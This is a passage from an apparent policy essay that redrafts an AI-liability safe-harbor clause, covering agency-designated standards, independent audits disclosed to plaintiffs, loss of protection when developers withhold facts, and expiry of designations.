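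4. A developer may cite its compliance only if an auditor chosen by the agency has confirmed it and the plaintiff has received the full audit report.
5. A developer loses these protections if it withheld material facts from the auditor or the agency. It also loses them if it knew of a danger, or the required tests would have revealed it, and it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.
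6. Each designation expires after two years. Only the agency may amend or renew it. Anyone may petition for a change, and the agency must answer with reasons within 90 days.

Replacing "recognized industry standards" with a designated standard stops a trade group from recognizing a standard it wrote itself. Tying the standard to a named harm prevents a chatbot company from using a cybersecurity certificate in a case about suicide. Industry experts can still write the standard, but the public can see who employed them.

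Changing the presumption to evidence matters because a presumption could help a developer end a case early, before the plaintiff has obtained the internal documents needed to rebut it. It could also lead a jury to think the state had approved the product. The ban on fines gives companies some certainty in return, without taking anything from the people they injure.

The word "meets" in the original clause would let a developer assess itself. The new version requires a confirmed audit and prevents the developer from choosing the auditor. Plaintiffs need the full report, including the audit's terms and methods, to interpret the findings. As the federal agency NTIA notes, AI audits take many forms and answer different questions. A court could order the plaintiff to keep trade secrets confidential. Giving plaintiffs the full report also closes a gap in California's SB 813, under which a developer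 might cite an audit without disclosing its findings.

Developers lose protection for facts they withhold, which gives them a reason to be candid with the auditor. Dangers that the required tests would have revealed count even if the developer skipped those tests, so skipping them brings no advantage. The term "reasonable steps" is open to argument, but a developer that promptly restricts a dangerous feature should not lose its protection because a permanent fix takes longer.

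The two-year and 90-day limits are judgment calls. Shorter periods would keep the standard more current but could overwhelm a small agency. If the agency missed the renewal date, developers could no longer rely on the standard for conduct after that date, so they would have a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

This version would cost more than the original and need a competent agency and enough independent auditors. A state without them could still tell its courts to treat compliance as evidence only about the harm the standard covers, and to disregard it when a developer has hidden material facts.
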